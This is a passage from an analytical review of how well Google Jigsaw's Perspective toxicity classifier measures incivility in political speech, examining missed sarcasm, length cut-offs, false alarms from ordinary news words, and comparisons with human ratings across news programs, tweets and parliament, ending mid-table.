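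Missed sarcasm can't fully explain the reversed order. If Perspective had flagged exactly the 21 *Maddow* turns that the reader marked, the program would have averaged 1.24 flagged turns per broadcast, still below the *NewsHour*'s 1.41. False alarms on the *NewsHour* contributed at least as much to the reversal as misses on *Maddow* did. The newscast's guests sometimes used rude words in remarks that were civil overall. A teacher from a school where there had been a shooting called the idea of arming teachers the "stupidest" thing they had ever heard, and someone describing the aftermath of a disaster said that life "sucks right now". In the study's word-by-word tests, ordinary news vocabulary could also raise scores.

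### What a correlation of 0.51 means

Toxicity scores and human ratings had a correlation of 0.51 across the 219 passages and 0.29 across the 51 transcripts. VentureBeat's *AI displays bias and inflexibility in civility detection, study finds* (2021) incorrectly stated that the raters and Perspective "only agreed 51% of the time", but a correlation of 0.51 does not mean 51% agreement.

An agreement rate is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. Calculating one here would require cutoffs, because people gave ratings from 1 to 10 and the classifier gave scores from 0 to 1. A correlation needs no cutoffs, but it can differ greatly from the agreement rate. In the earlier example of five invented speeches, the correlation was also 0.51, because the classifier missed the sarcastic one. But if a rating above 5 means uncivil and a score above 0.5 means toxic, that classifier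 agrees with people on four of the five speeches, or 80%.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. That share is 26% for the passages and about 8% for the transcripts.

Disagreement among the raters explains little of this shortfall. If every pair had agreed as poorly as the worst one, with a correlation of 0.65, the standard formula would put the reliability of two raters' average at 2 × 0.65 ÷ (1 + 0.65), or 0.79. A perfect measure of incivility would then correlate with that average at the square root of 0.79, about 0.89, which is far above Perspective's 0.51.

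The correlation of 0.51 also depends heavily on one program. Perspective's scores barely changed as human ratings went from 1 to 6. They rose only when ratings exceeded 6, mostly for passages from *Hannity*. False alarms were rare, since only one passage that people rated civil or borderline scored above 0.5. The scores might help a researcher find the nastiest minutes of *Hannity*, but they carry almost no information for comparing two fairly civil programs.

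The way the researchers chose the passages probably makes Perspective look more accurate than it would on ordinary news. Nearly half of the passages contain a turn that a reader had picked out as uncivil. Such turns are rare in an ordinary broadcast, and including many extreme cases usually raises a correlation. In a random sample of news, most passages would be rated below 6, where Perspective hardly distinguishes between them, so the correlation would likely be lower.

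The transcript correlation matters more to political scientists because it describes whole broadcasts. Random errors would partly cancel out over a broadcast, making the correlation higher for transcripts than for passages. It was lower, as one would expect if the errors were systematic. The comparison isn't exact, because the transcript figures are counts of turns and depend on a single reader. With only 51 transcripts, the observed correlation of 0.29 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.52.

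### Where the disrespect lies

The passages show why the scores and ratings diverge. In one from *Maddow*, a speaker discusses whether the president can spend money without the approval of Congress. Raters gave it 7.75 and Perspective gave it 0.15. The speaker advises the president to take a few moments over the Constitution, adds "I know he doesn't read", suggests that perhaps someone could read the relevant sections, and ends by calling him "his majesty".

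Only the royal title is clearly sarcastic. The remark about reading is a literal and harsh criticism, implying that the president is too lazy or too ignorant to read the document he swore to uphold. But none of its words is rude. "He doesn't read" would be harmless if said about a toddler, and a listener has to infer the insult to the president before taking offense. By the definitions used here, this passage is indirect incivility with some sarcasm.

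The Fourth of July passage (7.63 against 0.10) is almost entirely sarcastic. The speaker calls the president's proposal for fireworks and a parade in Washington "a bold idea", then says he will presumably issue an executive order to make the new year begin on the first of January. The speaker adds that the president will claim to have invented a new ball game, played with a stick and a series of bases, as well as rap music and the summer vacation.

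Taken literally, the passage is a list of announcements about calendars and sports, most of them flattering to the president. The joke depends on knowing that Washington already has fireworks on the Fourth of July and that baseball already exists. Listeners who know this hear the passage as mocking the president for taking credit for whatever he has just noticed. Because the least friendly word in the passage may be "stick", a classifier that relies on wording has very little evidence of the mockery.

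A *Hannity* passage about a congressional deal on border wall funding got a human rating of 8.13, only 0.38 points above the passage about the Constitution, but its toxicity score of 0.80 was more than five times as high as that passage's. The speaker calls the agreement a "garbage deal" and the lawmakers behind it "swamp creatures", then addresses hostile journalists as "you psychos" and tells them they are "too stupid to listen". Readers can recognize these insults without knowing anything about the border wall, and the insults closely resemble the abuse in the online comments used to train Perspective.

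### Could a length limit explain the low scores?

Perspective may have missed the mockery simply because it never processed the words. A 200-word passage has roughly 1,150 characters. If the service scored only the first 501, it left more than half of each passage unscored, possibly including the uncivil part.

The figure of 501 comes from *Hacker's Paradise* (2023), a study by Talas and Hutchings of the song lyrics that members of a cybercrime forum post for one another. They had people label 120 of these posts and noticed that one full of swear words had scored only 0.18. The post opened with a few lines of mild commentary, and without them the score rose to 0.63. The researchers then placed harmless filler text of different lengths in front of all the posts. Once the filler reached 501 characters, the score stopped depending on what came after it. Using 501 blank spaces as the filler gave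 every post a score of 0.14.

Other accounts give much higher limits. The documentation for *perspective package*, a tool for using the service in the programming language R, gives a maximum of 3,000 bytes per request, or about 3,000 characters of English. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, give 20 kilobytes, citing Perspective's documentation as of October 2022. These limits describe how much text a user may send. The service could accept a long text and score only its beginning, so the limits don't contradict the finding about lyrics. Talas and Hutchings saw this happen with requests that were all under 4 kilobytes. The service returned no error, and its response listed the score as applying to the entire text. They reported the problem to Google as a bug.

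Prabhumoye and colleagues also scored ten documents whole and then in chunks, though for a different purpose. The results often differed. One document of 9,917 characters scored 0.09 as a whole but averaged 0.24 when split into chunks of up to 5,000 characters. A cut-off would explain the lower score if the document opened mildly, because only the opening would be scored. However, ten documents are too few to confirm a cut-off, and a model that processed the full text might also score a long document differently from its parts.

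The cut-off seems to have come after the news study. Hede and colleagues published their results in April 2021. That December, Jigsaw launched a new model for ten additional languages. Lees and colleagues, who built it, trained it on sequences of at most 512 bytes, very close to 501 characters of English. English and the other existing languages stayed on their older models, and the team planned to move them later. If English moved before 2023, the new model's input length could be the limit Talas and Hutchings found. The R package's documentation describes an older type of model that took whole words as input. This doesn't prove that the older model had no cut-off, but a limit found in 2023 can't be assumed for scores from 2021 or earlier.

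Other behavior of the service changed over the years. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) compared published Perspective scores with new ones for the same texts. The score for the start of one sentence, which contained a vulgar word for liars, rose from 0.10 to 0.78. But most of the scores that crossed the toxicity threshold fell below it, and according to Hartmann and colleagues the number of texts counted as toxic in that collection dropped by 49%.

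The news passages also suggest that the classifier processed late insults in one passage and missed early mockery in another. In the *Hannity* passage, "psychos" and "stupid" come well after the 501st character of the printed text. The strongest language before that point is "garbage deal" and "swamp creatures", which seems mild for a score of 0.80. In the Fourth of July passage, the joke about the calendar and much of the one about baseball fall within the first 501 characters, yet the score was 0.10. This check is approximate because Hede and colleagues printed only portions of what they scored, and the Fourth of July excerpt begins mid-sentence.

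The single-turn results are also evidence against a length limit as the main cause. A turn of 40 to 50 words has fewer than 300 characters, well within the limit, and Perspective still reversed the order of *Maddow* and the *NewsHour*. Very long turns are an exception. If a transcript treats a host's opening monologue as one turn, a cut-off would hide most of it and lower *Maddow*'s count more than the *NewsHour*'s.

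A length limit probably doesn't explain the low scores in this study. It is a bigger concern for studies that sent long texts to Perspective from about 2022 on, because Perspective could have left insults as well as jokes near the end of a text unscored.

### How far the evidence about sarcasm goes

Hede and colleagues noticed that some *Maddow* passages had high human ratings but low scores, reread them and found that the incivility was sarcastic and indirect. The printed examples support this. But they didn't label or count sarcastic passages, so the study doesn't report recall for sarcastic speech or compare it with other speech that people found equally uncivil. Researchers who know that a passage scored low and are looking for a reason may also see sarcasm more readily than other readers would.

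The explanation rests on few passages. Only 13 of the 44 from *Maddow* were built around an uncivil turn, and the paper gives three as examples of misses. In the third, rated 7.50 and scored 0.12, a speaker asks whether anything in this presidency is settled before the morning show *Fox & Friends* says so. *Maddow*'s average was 0.02 below the *NewsHour*'s, a total of 0.88 across the 44 passages. Adding about 0.07 to the score of each of the 13 would have made the averages equal and removed the reversal for passages.

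The study also includes only one program from each network, and two of the three are largely the work of one host. Differences between *Maddow* and *Hannity* may therefore reflect the hosts' vocabulary, topics and guests as well as their use of sarcasm. The researchers mention a "high-brow register" alongside sarcasm as a reason for the misses, so a sincere insult in long words might also score low. The study cannot show that MSNBC is more sarcastic than Fox, or that liberals are more sarcastic than conservatives. February 2019 was also an unusual month, with a presidential emergency declaration in the news.

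Because the researchers deliberately chose uncivil passages, the averages don't represent the programs as a whole. *Hannity*'s 7.09 is high partly because 70% of its passages contained a turn that a reader had marked as uncivil, compared with 30% for *Maddow* and 19% for the *NewsHour*. A random minute of *Hannity* would probably get a lower rating. This doesn't invalidate the comparison between people and Perspective, since both judged the same passages. To address the selection problem, the researchers had begun adding passages from randomly selected moments in later months.

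The raters' politics could have affected their ratings, but the paper doesn't report their party loyalties. If most of them leaned left, as students at many American universities do, they may have rated *Hannity* more harshly and *Maddow* more leniently, given the small partisan effects that Vargiu and colleagues measured. That would exaggerate the gap between the two programs' human ratings. A politically balanced panel would then have rated the *Maddow* passages as even more uncivil, making Perspective's misses look slightly worse.

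Hede and colleagues conclude that social scientists shouldn't use Perspective to study incivility in political discourse. Three programs from one month are a narrow basis for such broad advice. Still, the burden of proof is now on anyone who wants to use the scores this way, because a classifier that works on online comments gave a misleading comparison the first time someone tested it on news programs.

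The passages and ratings that the researchers released would allow a stronger test of the sarcasm explanation. Two people could label the incivility in each passage as sarcastic, indirect but literal, or openly insulting, without seeing any scores. The test would then compare the scores of passages from the same program that people rated about equally uncivil. If sarcastic passages from *Hannity* also scored far below openly insulting ones, the host's vocabulary and politics would be much less plausible as the cause. Most of the evidence would have to come from *Hannity*, since the 13 uncivil passages from *Maddow* are too few to divide into three groups.

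## Finding out why sarcastic speech scores low

Sarcastic speech can score low because annotators missed the sarcasm when labeling the training data, because the model didn't learn to recognize it from accurate labels, or because the text leaves out something that listeners knew. Formal vocabulary can also hide an attack that isn't sarcastic. The remedy depends on the cause. A more powerful model won't help if the text lacks the necessary information, and more context won't help if annotators labeled mockery as harmless.

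### What a listener has to work out

Suppose a transport minister calls a new rail timetable "a triumph of planning", and on its first morning half the trains don't run. An opposition member then says, "Congratulations to the minister on a triumph of planning."

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained such remarks as saying something the speaker plainly doesn't mean. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is trying to tell the truth. Here the words are praise, but everyone in the chamber knows about the trains, and the speaker knows that they know. So listeners assume the speaker is neither lying nor badly informed, and look for a related claim the speaker could sincerely make. The obvious one is the opposite, that the planning was terrible. Grice later added that irony must also express a hostile judgment or a feeling such as contempt, which makes the remark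 disrespectful.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected in 1981 that this doesn't explain why anyone would say the opposite of what they mean. In their account, the speaker echoes someone else's thought to show contempt for it. The opposition member is repeating the minister's boast, and listeners understand the sarcasm when they recognize whose words these are. Their account also covers sarcasm that is literally true. "I do admire a minister who keeps his promises" may be a sincere general statement, but it is an attack if this minister has just broken one.

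The two accounts differ on what information would help a rater who missed the sarcasm. On Grice's account, the rater needs to know that the trains didn't run, while on Sperber and Wilson's, the rater also needs to know what the minister said. A researcher can tell one group of raters that the trains didn't run, another what the minister said, and a third both, then see which information raises the incivility ratings.

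The echo account also explains why sarcasm is so often worded as praise. People usually hope for competence and success, so a speaker can echo those hopes whenever things go wrong. Sarcastic blame is less common because it usually requires someone to have made the criticism first. A classifier that associates friendly words with harmless text will therefore tend to score sarcasm too low.

Sarcastic comments tend to use friendly words. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of comments, all from a Canadian newspaper's website, that Jigsaw and the University of Oxford had labeled for sarcasm. In *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (2021), a program rated how positive or negative the wording of these comments was. Sarcastic comments were the most positive category, ahead even of the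 healthy ones, although no category was far from neutral.

Some sarcasm is instead friendly but rudely worded, as when colleagues pretend to abuse each other. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) inspected Wikipedia comments that a classifier had labeled toxic and found several that were clearly sarcastic or self-deprecating. The commenters had used rough language to keep the exchange friendly. A classifier that relies on wording would flag comments like these as well as miss contempt that is expressed politely.

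Whether a statement is "plainly" untrue also depends on the audience. Price and colleagues' annotators labeled the comment "Iran and Turkey are the BEST places to be a woman!" as sarcastic, with 72% confidence. None of the annotators lived in Iran or Turkey, and a reader who agreed with the comment would not have read it as sarcastic.

### What the labels taught the model

Perspective's raters saw comments in isolation. Most people shown only the remark about the timetable would think a member was congratulating a minister. If one rater in ten objected, the model's training target would be 0.1, and a score of 0.1 would be an accurate prediction of the raters' judgments.

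A researcher can investigate why sarcastic comments score low by showing the ones Perspective missed to new raters, without context, and asking them the same question that Perspective's original raters answered. If few of the new raters call a comment toxic, its low score matches the kind of label the model was trained on. If most of them do, the model is at fault.

Labels depend heavily on the instructions raters receive. Nario, Lees and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*, collected comments from news sites that had low Perspective scores and that at most 40% of the original raters had called toxic. They then gave new raters a guide to covert offense, which included sarcasm, and asked them to think of people who might find the text derogatory. The new raters called the comment covertly offensive in 38.1% of their judgments, so people who were looking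 for offense could see some of it in the text alone. However, all the comments mentioned identity groups, so the result may not apply to mockery of other subjects, such as a minister's timetable.

Raters may also notice sarcasm and not mind it. In Price and colleagues' collection, sarcasm had slightly negative correlations with the other five faults, such as hostility and condescension. This is partly because the researchers calculated the correlations only among comments with at least one fault, which makes any two faults seem less likely to occur together. But hostility and antagonism had a clearly positive correlation in the same calculation, so the annotators do seem to have seen sarcasm as separate from the other faults.

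Open insults are much easier for a classifier to learn. "Idiot" appears mostly in comments that raters call toxic, and "congratulations" mostly in harmless ones, so either word is a good clue. A toy model with invented weights shows what happens when words are the only clue. It starts at −3 and adds a weight for each word: +4 for "idiot", +1.5 for "incompetent", −0.8 for "congratulations", −0.5 for "triumph" and 0 for everything else. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

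| Sentence | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The minister is an incompetent idiot. | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Nobody should call the minister an idiot. | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| The minister spoke about planning. | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Congratulations to the minister on a triumph of planning. | −4.3 | 0.01 |

The sarcastic attack scores lower than the neutral sentence because its words are friendlier. The model also wrongly flags someone who is defending the minister.

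Perspective was more sophisticated than this. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw's early experiments ignored word order, but the production version represented each word by a list of numbers that placed words with similar uses close together. *A Gladiatorial Arena*, Alvarez and Morrier's 2023 study of Canada's parliament, describes a later design in which Jigsaw first trained large multilingual models and then used them to train a smaller network for each language. The smaller networks worked mainly from short runs of neighboring words. Such a network can learn that "not an idiot" differs from "an idiot", but "a triumph of planning" is worded as praise even when the speaker is being sarcastic.

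Published scores fit this account. Nario and colleagues report a score of 0.98 for "you are an idiot" and 0.28 for a remark to an engineering student by someone who always pictures engineers as men. Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, report 0.1 for a demeaning joke with the punch line "A bench can support a family." *#ContextMatters* (2021), which examined messages to women in politics, reports that many slights use positive language. The scored remarks were all chosen as examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

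### What newer models can and cannot recover

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, represents each word based on all the others in the text, so it can learn patterns that extend across a sentence, such as praise too extravagant for its subject. Price and colleagues trained BERT on their labeled comments and compared it with people. They repeatedly set aside one annotator's answers, then measured how well those answers and BERT's scores matched the combined judgment of the other annotators. The table gives the AUC for each.

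| Attribute | Share of comments | One annotator | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 2.5% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Antagonistic | 4.7% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Dismissive | 3.1% | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Condescending | 5.5% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Unfair generalization | 2.0% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Sarcastic | 4.3% | 0.72 | 0.64 |

BERT did worse than a person only on sarcasm. People evidently found clues in the text that BERT didn't use, probably by drawing on what they knew about the subject. Missing context can't explain the gap, because the annotators also saw each comment alone. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, since sarcastic comments were more common than hostile ones. *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* reports a similar pattern for another type of neural network, with an AUC of 0.57 for sarcasm and 0.81 for hostility.

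Jigsaw's 2021 multilingual model works with characters instead of a fixed vocabulary. It learns how to group neighboring characters, which helps when people disguise an insult, such as "1d1ot". When Lees and colleagues replaced letters in English comments with lookalikes, their model outperformed the others at every level of disguise. After extra training, it also correctly classified 90.8% of test sentences for hateful use of emoji. But it did no better on covert toxicity than a similar-sized model that splits text into word fragments. Working with characters helps a model recognize disguised words, but a sarcastic phrase like "a triumph of planning" has no disguised words to recognize.

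The covert toxicity test is unusually hard because Nario and colleagues built it from comments that Perspective had already scored low, which leaves out the indirect attacks that a classifier can catch. Better labels clearly helped on a different set of posts, which included slights against social groups. There, their extra training raised the AUC of a BERT model from 0.67 to 0.78. Recall rose from 0.29 to 0.62 at a threshold of 0.3, but only from 0.04 to 0.18 at the usual threshold of 0.5, where a researcher would hardly have noticed the improvement.

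A classifier cannot distinguish sincere and sarcastic uses of the same sentence without information from outside the text. Suppose 100 people post the sentence about the triumph of planning, and 70 are loyal supporters who mean it while 30 are being sarcastic. A text-only classifier must give all 100 posts the same score, and the most accurate score is 0.3, the share that are attacks. At a threshold of 0.5 the classifier misses all 30 attacks, and at 0.2 it catches them but also flags the 70 sincere posts.

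### Context that the text leaves out

The previous remark is the easiest kind of context to supply. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, give the example of a Wikipedia editor who replied "Great argument!" to someone who had just called another person stupid. The researchers had two groups rate 250 Wikipedia comments, one with the previous comment and discussion title and one without. Adding this context changed the majority verdict for 13 comments, nine to toxic and four to harmless.

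A larger experiment found the opposite tendency. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 news-site comments that people had rated without context and had different people rate them with the previous post visible. The share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. Many of these changes may be due to chance, because ten people rated each comment without context and only five rated it with context. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, 94.7% of comments kept the same label.

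The two results can both be right, because context corrects errors in both directions. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) examined why context changed the verdicts in a sample of 250 comments. Comments that stopped seeming toxic often contained swear words used for emphasis, usually in a neutral conversation, while those that started to seem toxic most often followed something negative. Sarcastic attacks probably fall mainly in the second group. In one of Xenos and colleagues' examples, someone answers "Oh Don you are soooo predictable" with "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale". About 37% of raters objected to the reply by itself, and 80% objected after seeing the comment it answered.

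Giving the same context to a classifier has been less useful. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several models with and without the previous comment and found no improvement, probably because too few of the training comments depended on it. Xenos and colleagues joined each comment to the previous post and sent the pair to Perspective as one text. Perspective's errors on comments whose ratings depended on context shrank but remained large. This method is also crude, since a rude post can raise the score of a polite reply.

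Listeners also hear the speaker's voice and know who is speaking, whom the remark is about and what has happened lately. Congratulations from the minister's own party would probably be sincere. How much each kind of context matters depends on the study. In Hede and colleagues' comparison of news programs, raters read the same 200-word passages that Perspective scored, so tone of voice and earlier turns gave them no advantage. They noticed mockery that Perspective missed because they knew American politics.

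Researchers can test the role of such knowledge by replacing the names, places and events in a passage with invented ones. If new raters find the altered passage much less uncivil, the original raters relied on background knowledge. If the ratings hardly change, the wording itself conveys the contempt, and a better model could in principle detect it.

### Formal language

Parliaments often forbid members to call one another liars or fools, so a member who wants to be rude has a reason to be indirect. Alvarez and Morrier used Perspective to score 122,084 contributions to Question Period in the Canadian House of Commons, where members question the government. The average toxicity score was 0.054, three-quarters of the scores were 0.066 or lower, and the highest was 0.72. The low scores could mean that members are polite, that they attack each other indirectly, or that Perspective responds poorly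 to formal speech. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

Sarcasm and formality often occur together, which makes it easy to blame one for the effect of the other. Varying them separately solves this problem:

| | Plain wording | Formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | The minister made a stupid mess of the trains. | The minister's grasp of his brief is lamentably slight. |
| Sarcastic | Nice job on the trains, minister. | The House will wish to congratulate the minister on a triumph of planning. |

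A researcher would need several dozen sets like this, with raters confirming that the four versions are about equally uncivil. If formal insults score as low as formal sarcasm, formality is enough to cause a miss. If plain sarcasm also scores low, sarcasm can cause misses on its own. Both could easily be true, and no study described here has tried to separate the two effects.

### Ordinary words that raise scores

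False alarms raise some speakers' averages, just as missed sarcasm lowers others'. Hede and colleagues looked for the words that caused these false alarms. They chose 2,671 words from the three news programs, favoring those that contributed most to differences between the programs' scores. They put each word into five short sentences, including "We wrote WORD on the page" and "Did he say WORD?" These sentences only mention the word, so even a rude word doesn't make them rude.

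The researchers judged 65 of the words offensive. Sentences containing these words scored 0.48 on average, compared with 0.11 for sentences containing the other words. But 50 inoffensive words also produced a score of at least 0.5 in one or more sentences. Most of them referred to identity ("Muslim", "gay", "women") or to violence and sex ("killed", "shooting", "rape"). The others included "garbage", "brain" and "Dick", which was always someone's name in these programs.

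According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw had already tried to fix the problem with identity words by listing 51 of them and adding Wikipedia articles that contained them to the training data as harmless examples. Hede and colleagues' results suggest that the fix was incomplete. It was also never meant to cover words like "killed", which newscasts can hardly avoid.

Another 325 inoffensive words raised scores without bringing any sentence to 0.5. They include "president", "Republicans", "voters", "child", "she" and "you". Hede and colleagues suspect that "you" is on the list because online abuse often addresses its target directly. However, a word needed an average score of only about 0.11 to be included, compared with 0.09 for a group of common words that the researchers had drawn from low-scoring speech.

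Hede and colleagues worry that several mild trigger words in one sentence will together cause a false alarm. Their example of mockery about the Fourth of July suggests that this doesn't always happen. It contains at least six of the words ("president", "person", "people", "stick", "kid" and "you") but scored only 0.10.

More surprisingly, only 54% of the offensive words brought any sentence to 0.5, so Perspective wasn't just flagging every sentence that contained a bad word. Another 35% raised scores by the milder standard, which leaves about seven offensive words with no unusual effect. The 35% includes fairly weak insults such as "bozo" and "hoax", and a model that gave weak insults smaller weights could produce the same pattern. Comparing "You bozo" with "You didn't write bozo" would better test whether the model distinguishes using an insult from mentioning one.

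False alarms and missed sarcasm can together reverse a ranking, as happened with *Maddow* and the *NewsHour*. The share of texts that a classifier flags equals recall × the uncivil share + the false-alarm rate × the civil share. (The false-alarm rate is the share of civil texts that it flags.) Here are two invented programs:

| | Satirical program | Newscast |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil according to raters | 20% | 5% |
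| Recall | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 8% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 5.8% | 11.6% |

In this example, the classifier ranks the programs incorrectly only because it makes both errors. If its recall for the satirical program were also 0.80, it would flag 16.8% of that program and rank the programs correctly. It would also rank them correctly if its false-alarm rate on the newscast were 1%, because it would then flag only about 5% of the newscast.

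The real programs differed in a similar way. The 50 stronger triggers appeared in 196 segments of the *NewsHour* and 55 of *Maddow*. Part of that difference may come from the *NewsHour* having more segments, but a newscast that reports on shootings and religious minorities will use such words even when it is polite.

### A diagnostic procedure

The researcher starts with texts from their own validation sample that people rated uncivil but the classifier scored low. Three tests can then narrow down the cause. Using them on Perspective requires scoring new texts before the service closes, but they also work on its replacements.

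**Rewrite each remark.** For every sarcastic miss, a writer produces a literal but indirect version, an open insult and a sincere compliment, keeping the target, topic and length the same. For the timetable remark, these could be:

- "Some ministers check whether the trains run before they boast."
- "The minister is a fool who can't run a railway."
- "The minister deserves credit for careful planning."

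The insults should be mild, because a rewrite full of swear words mostly tests the effect of swearing. New raters then judge all the versions without knowing which is the original. The main comparison should use only pairs that the raters found about equally uncivil, since an insult that is more uncivil than the sarcastic remark ought to score higher. If the insults in these pairs average 0.70 and the sarcastic remarks 0.08, the classifier is responding to the form of the attack. It is also failing to distinguish mockery from praise if sincere compliments average 0.08 too.

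**Add and remove context.** One group of raters sees the remark alone, and another sees it with the previous remark and a sentence about the events. Both groups rate only the remark itself. For remarks that score low without context, the ratings point to different causes:

| Rating without context | Rating with context | Likely cause of the low score |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | Uncivil | The text lacks information that listeners had |
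| Uncivil | Uncivil | The model or its training labels |
| Civil | Civil | The original raters were unusual, or they responded to something else, such as the speaker's voice |

In the second case, asking raters Perspective's original question helps distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the labels. The researcher can also give the classifier the context, but adding any text may change the score. The researcher should therefore score each remark once with the relevant context and, as a control, once with an unrelated passage of similar length and tone. For Perspective, the remark and the added text together must fit within 501 characters.

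**Tabulate errors by form.** Two people who haven't seen the scores sort the uncivil texts into open insults, literal but indirect attacks, and sarcasm. They also mark civil texts that quote an insult or mention identity or violence. An invented result might look like this, at a threshold of 0.5:

| Form | Texts | Flagged | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insult | 40 | 32 | 8 misses |
| Indirect but literal | 30 | 6 | 24 misses |
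| Sarcastic | 30 | 3 | 27 misses |
| Civil, with a quoted insult or a trigger word | 50 | 10 | 10 false alarms |
| Other civil text | 150 | 2 | 2 false alarms |

Recall is 0.80 for open insults, 0.20 for literal indirect attacks and 0.10 for sarcasm. With only 30 texts in each group, the difference between 0.20 and 0.10 could easily be chance. The classifier misses most indirect attacks, whether sarcastic or literal. A researcher who tested only sarcasm would have blamed sarcasm for the low scores, and training the classifier to recognize it would leave most literal indirect attacks undetected.

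## Checking other political texts and other classifiers

Three news programs from a single month can't show how common the problem is. Other researchers have compared Perspective with human judgment on tweets, parliamentary questions and TikTok videos, and they disagree about how well it works. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they asked raters to judge and where they set the threshold. Hardly any counted sarcasm separately, so most of the evidence concerns other indirect attacks or prejudice against social groups.

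### Tests that found large gaps

Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's toxicity scores for congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility in *Incivility or Invalidity?* (*American Politics Research*, 2025). Hartmann and colleagues report that F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

An F1 of 0.33 can come from mostly missing incivility or from mostly raising false alarms. A classifier would score 0.33 if it caught 20% of uncivil tweets and 94% of its flags were correct, or if it caught 94% of them and 20% of its flags were correct. The score therefore doesn't show that Perspective missed sarcasm, or even that misses were its main problem.

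No threshold gave an F1 above 0.33, which limits how common incivility can have been in the sample. A threshold of 0 flags every tweet, so recall is 1 and precision equals the share of uncivil tweets, *p*. F1 is then 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*), which is at most 0.33 only if *p* is no more than about 0.20. If the coders found nearly 20% of the tweets uncivil, Perspective did little better than flagging everything. If they found 5% uncivil, flagging everything would have given an F1 of only 0.10, and Perspective's scores did help distinguish uncivil tweets from the rest, though not well enough to label individual tweets reliably.

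*Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers* (Bruns, 2024) summarizes a talk Patrícia Rossini gave in February 2024. Students had coded more than 18,000 American and 24,000 British tweets about immigration, and the project also ran the tweets through a toxicity classifier. Profanity and insults got the highest scores. Discrimination, hostility and character assassination didn't score high, although Rossini considers some of these more harmful to democracy.

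Bruns gives this order without any scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. None of the three low-scoring categories is sarcasm. Someone can attack a politician's character sarcastically, but "she would sell her country for a speaking fee" is a sincere accusation with no rude words. Rossini's results are evidence that classifiers miss indirect incivility, but they don't show how much of it is sarcasm.

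Classifiers trained specifically on political speech also detect impoliteness better than intolerance. Penzel and colleagues trained five language models on their crowd-labeled tweets. The best F1 scores were 0.70 for impoliteness and 0.59 for intolerance. Their preferred model labeled 26.7% of impolite tweets and 44.0% of intolerant tweets as neutral.

When Penzel and colleagues checked their crowd workers against an expert, the workers identified impoliteness and intolerance about equally well. The models' worse performance on intolerance therefore probably reflects how they detect incivility, although intolerance was also the rarer category. Impolite tweets contained words such as "stupid", which are rude almost anywhere. The words most typical of intolerant tweets were names of political groups, such as "republicans" and "liberals", which also appear in many harmless tweets. Even with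 the full training set of about 9,000 tweets, a model detected intolerance less well than a model trained on only 1,000 tweets detected impoliteness.

Penzel and colleagues also tried two older incivility classifiers on their test tweets. One, which Davidson and colleagues had trained mainly to recognize incivility in Reddit comments, had a precision of 0.89 but a recall of 0.07, so it was usually right when it flagged a tweet but missed almost all the uncivil ones. The other, which Theocharis and colleagues had trained on 4,000 tweets labeled by people and 16,000 labeled by Perspective, had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.59. Theocharis and colleagues had reported that it mainly caught explicit insults and expletives, which were common in Penzel and colleagues' collection. The contrast shows how much recall depends on whether the test texts resemble the training texts.

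### Tests that found good agreement

Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, ran one of the more careful tests with results favorable to Perspective. They drew 3,000 random tweets from conversations involving five American news outlets, and three crowd workers labeled each one using Perspective's definition of toxicity. They used 600 of the tweets to choose a threshold of 0.531 and tested it on the other 2,400. Perspective's labels matched the majority label on 82% of those, with an AUC of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.63.

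Saveski and colleagues chose the threshold to balance precision and recall. If both were 0.63 in the test, the workers rated about 580 of the 2,400 tweets toxic, and Perspective caught some 370 of those, missing more than a third. A program that called every tweet harmless would have been right about 76% of the time, so Perspective's 82% accuracy is only a modest improvement. The AUC is better evidence for Perspective because it shows that toxic tweets usually scored higher than harmless ones.

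When Saveski and colleagues kept only tweets on which the workers were unanimous, accuracy rose to 91% and F1 to 0.73. That result gives little evidence about sarcasm, because a tweet drops out of the test if one worker in three misses the joke. Requiring unanimity therefore tends to remove the texts that are hardest for a classifier.

The Canadian parliament is a harder case for Perspective because members speak formally. Alvarez and Morrier randomly sampled 500 contributions to Question Period and separately judged whether each was toxic by Perspective's definition. Perspective's scores correlated at 0.442 with one author's labels and 0.408 with the other's. Alvarez and Morrier call this convincing evidence that the scores match expert judgment.

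Hede and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.51, and judged Perspective inadequate for analyzing incivility in the news. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because Hede and colleagues deliberately included many uncivil passages, which tends to raise a correlation, while Alvarez and Morrier used yes-or-no labels, which tend to lower it. Still, a correlation in this range isn't enough to judge Perspective without a closer look at its errors.

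Alvarez and Morrier also counted how many toxic contributions scored above the average. They treated their own labels as the predictions and Perspective's classifications as the standard, which swaps the usual meanings of precision and recall. The table uses the usual meanings.

| | First author's labels | Second author's labels |
|---|---|---|
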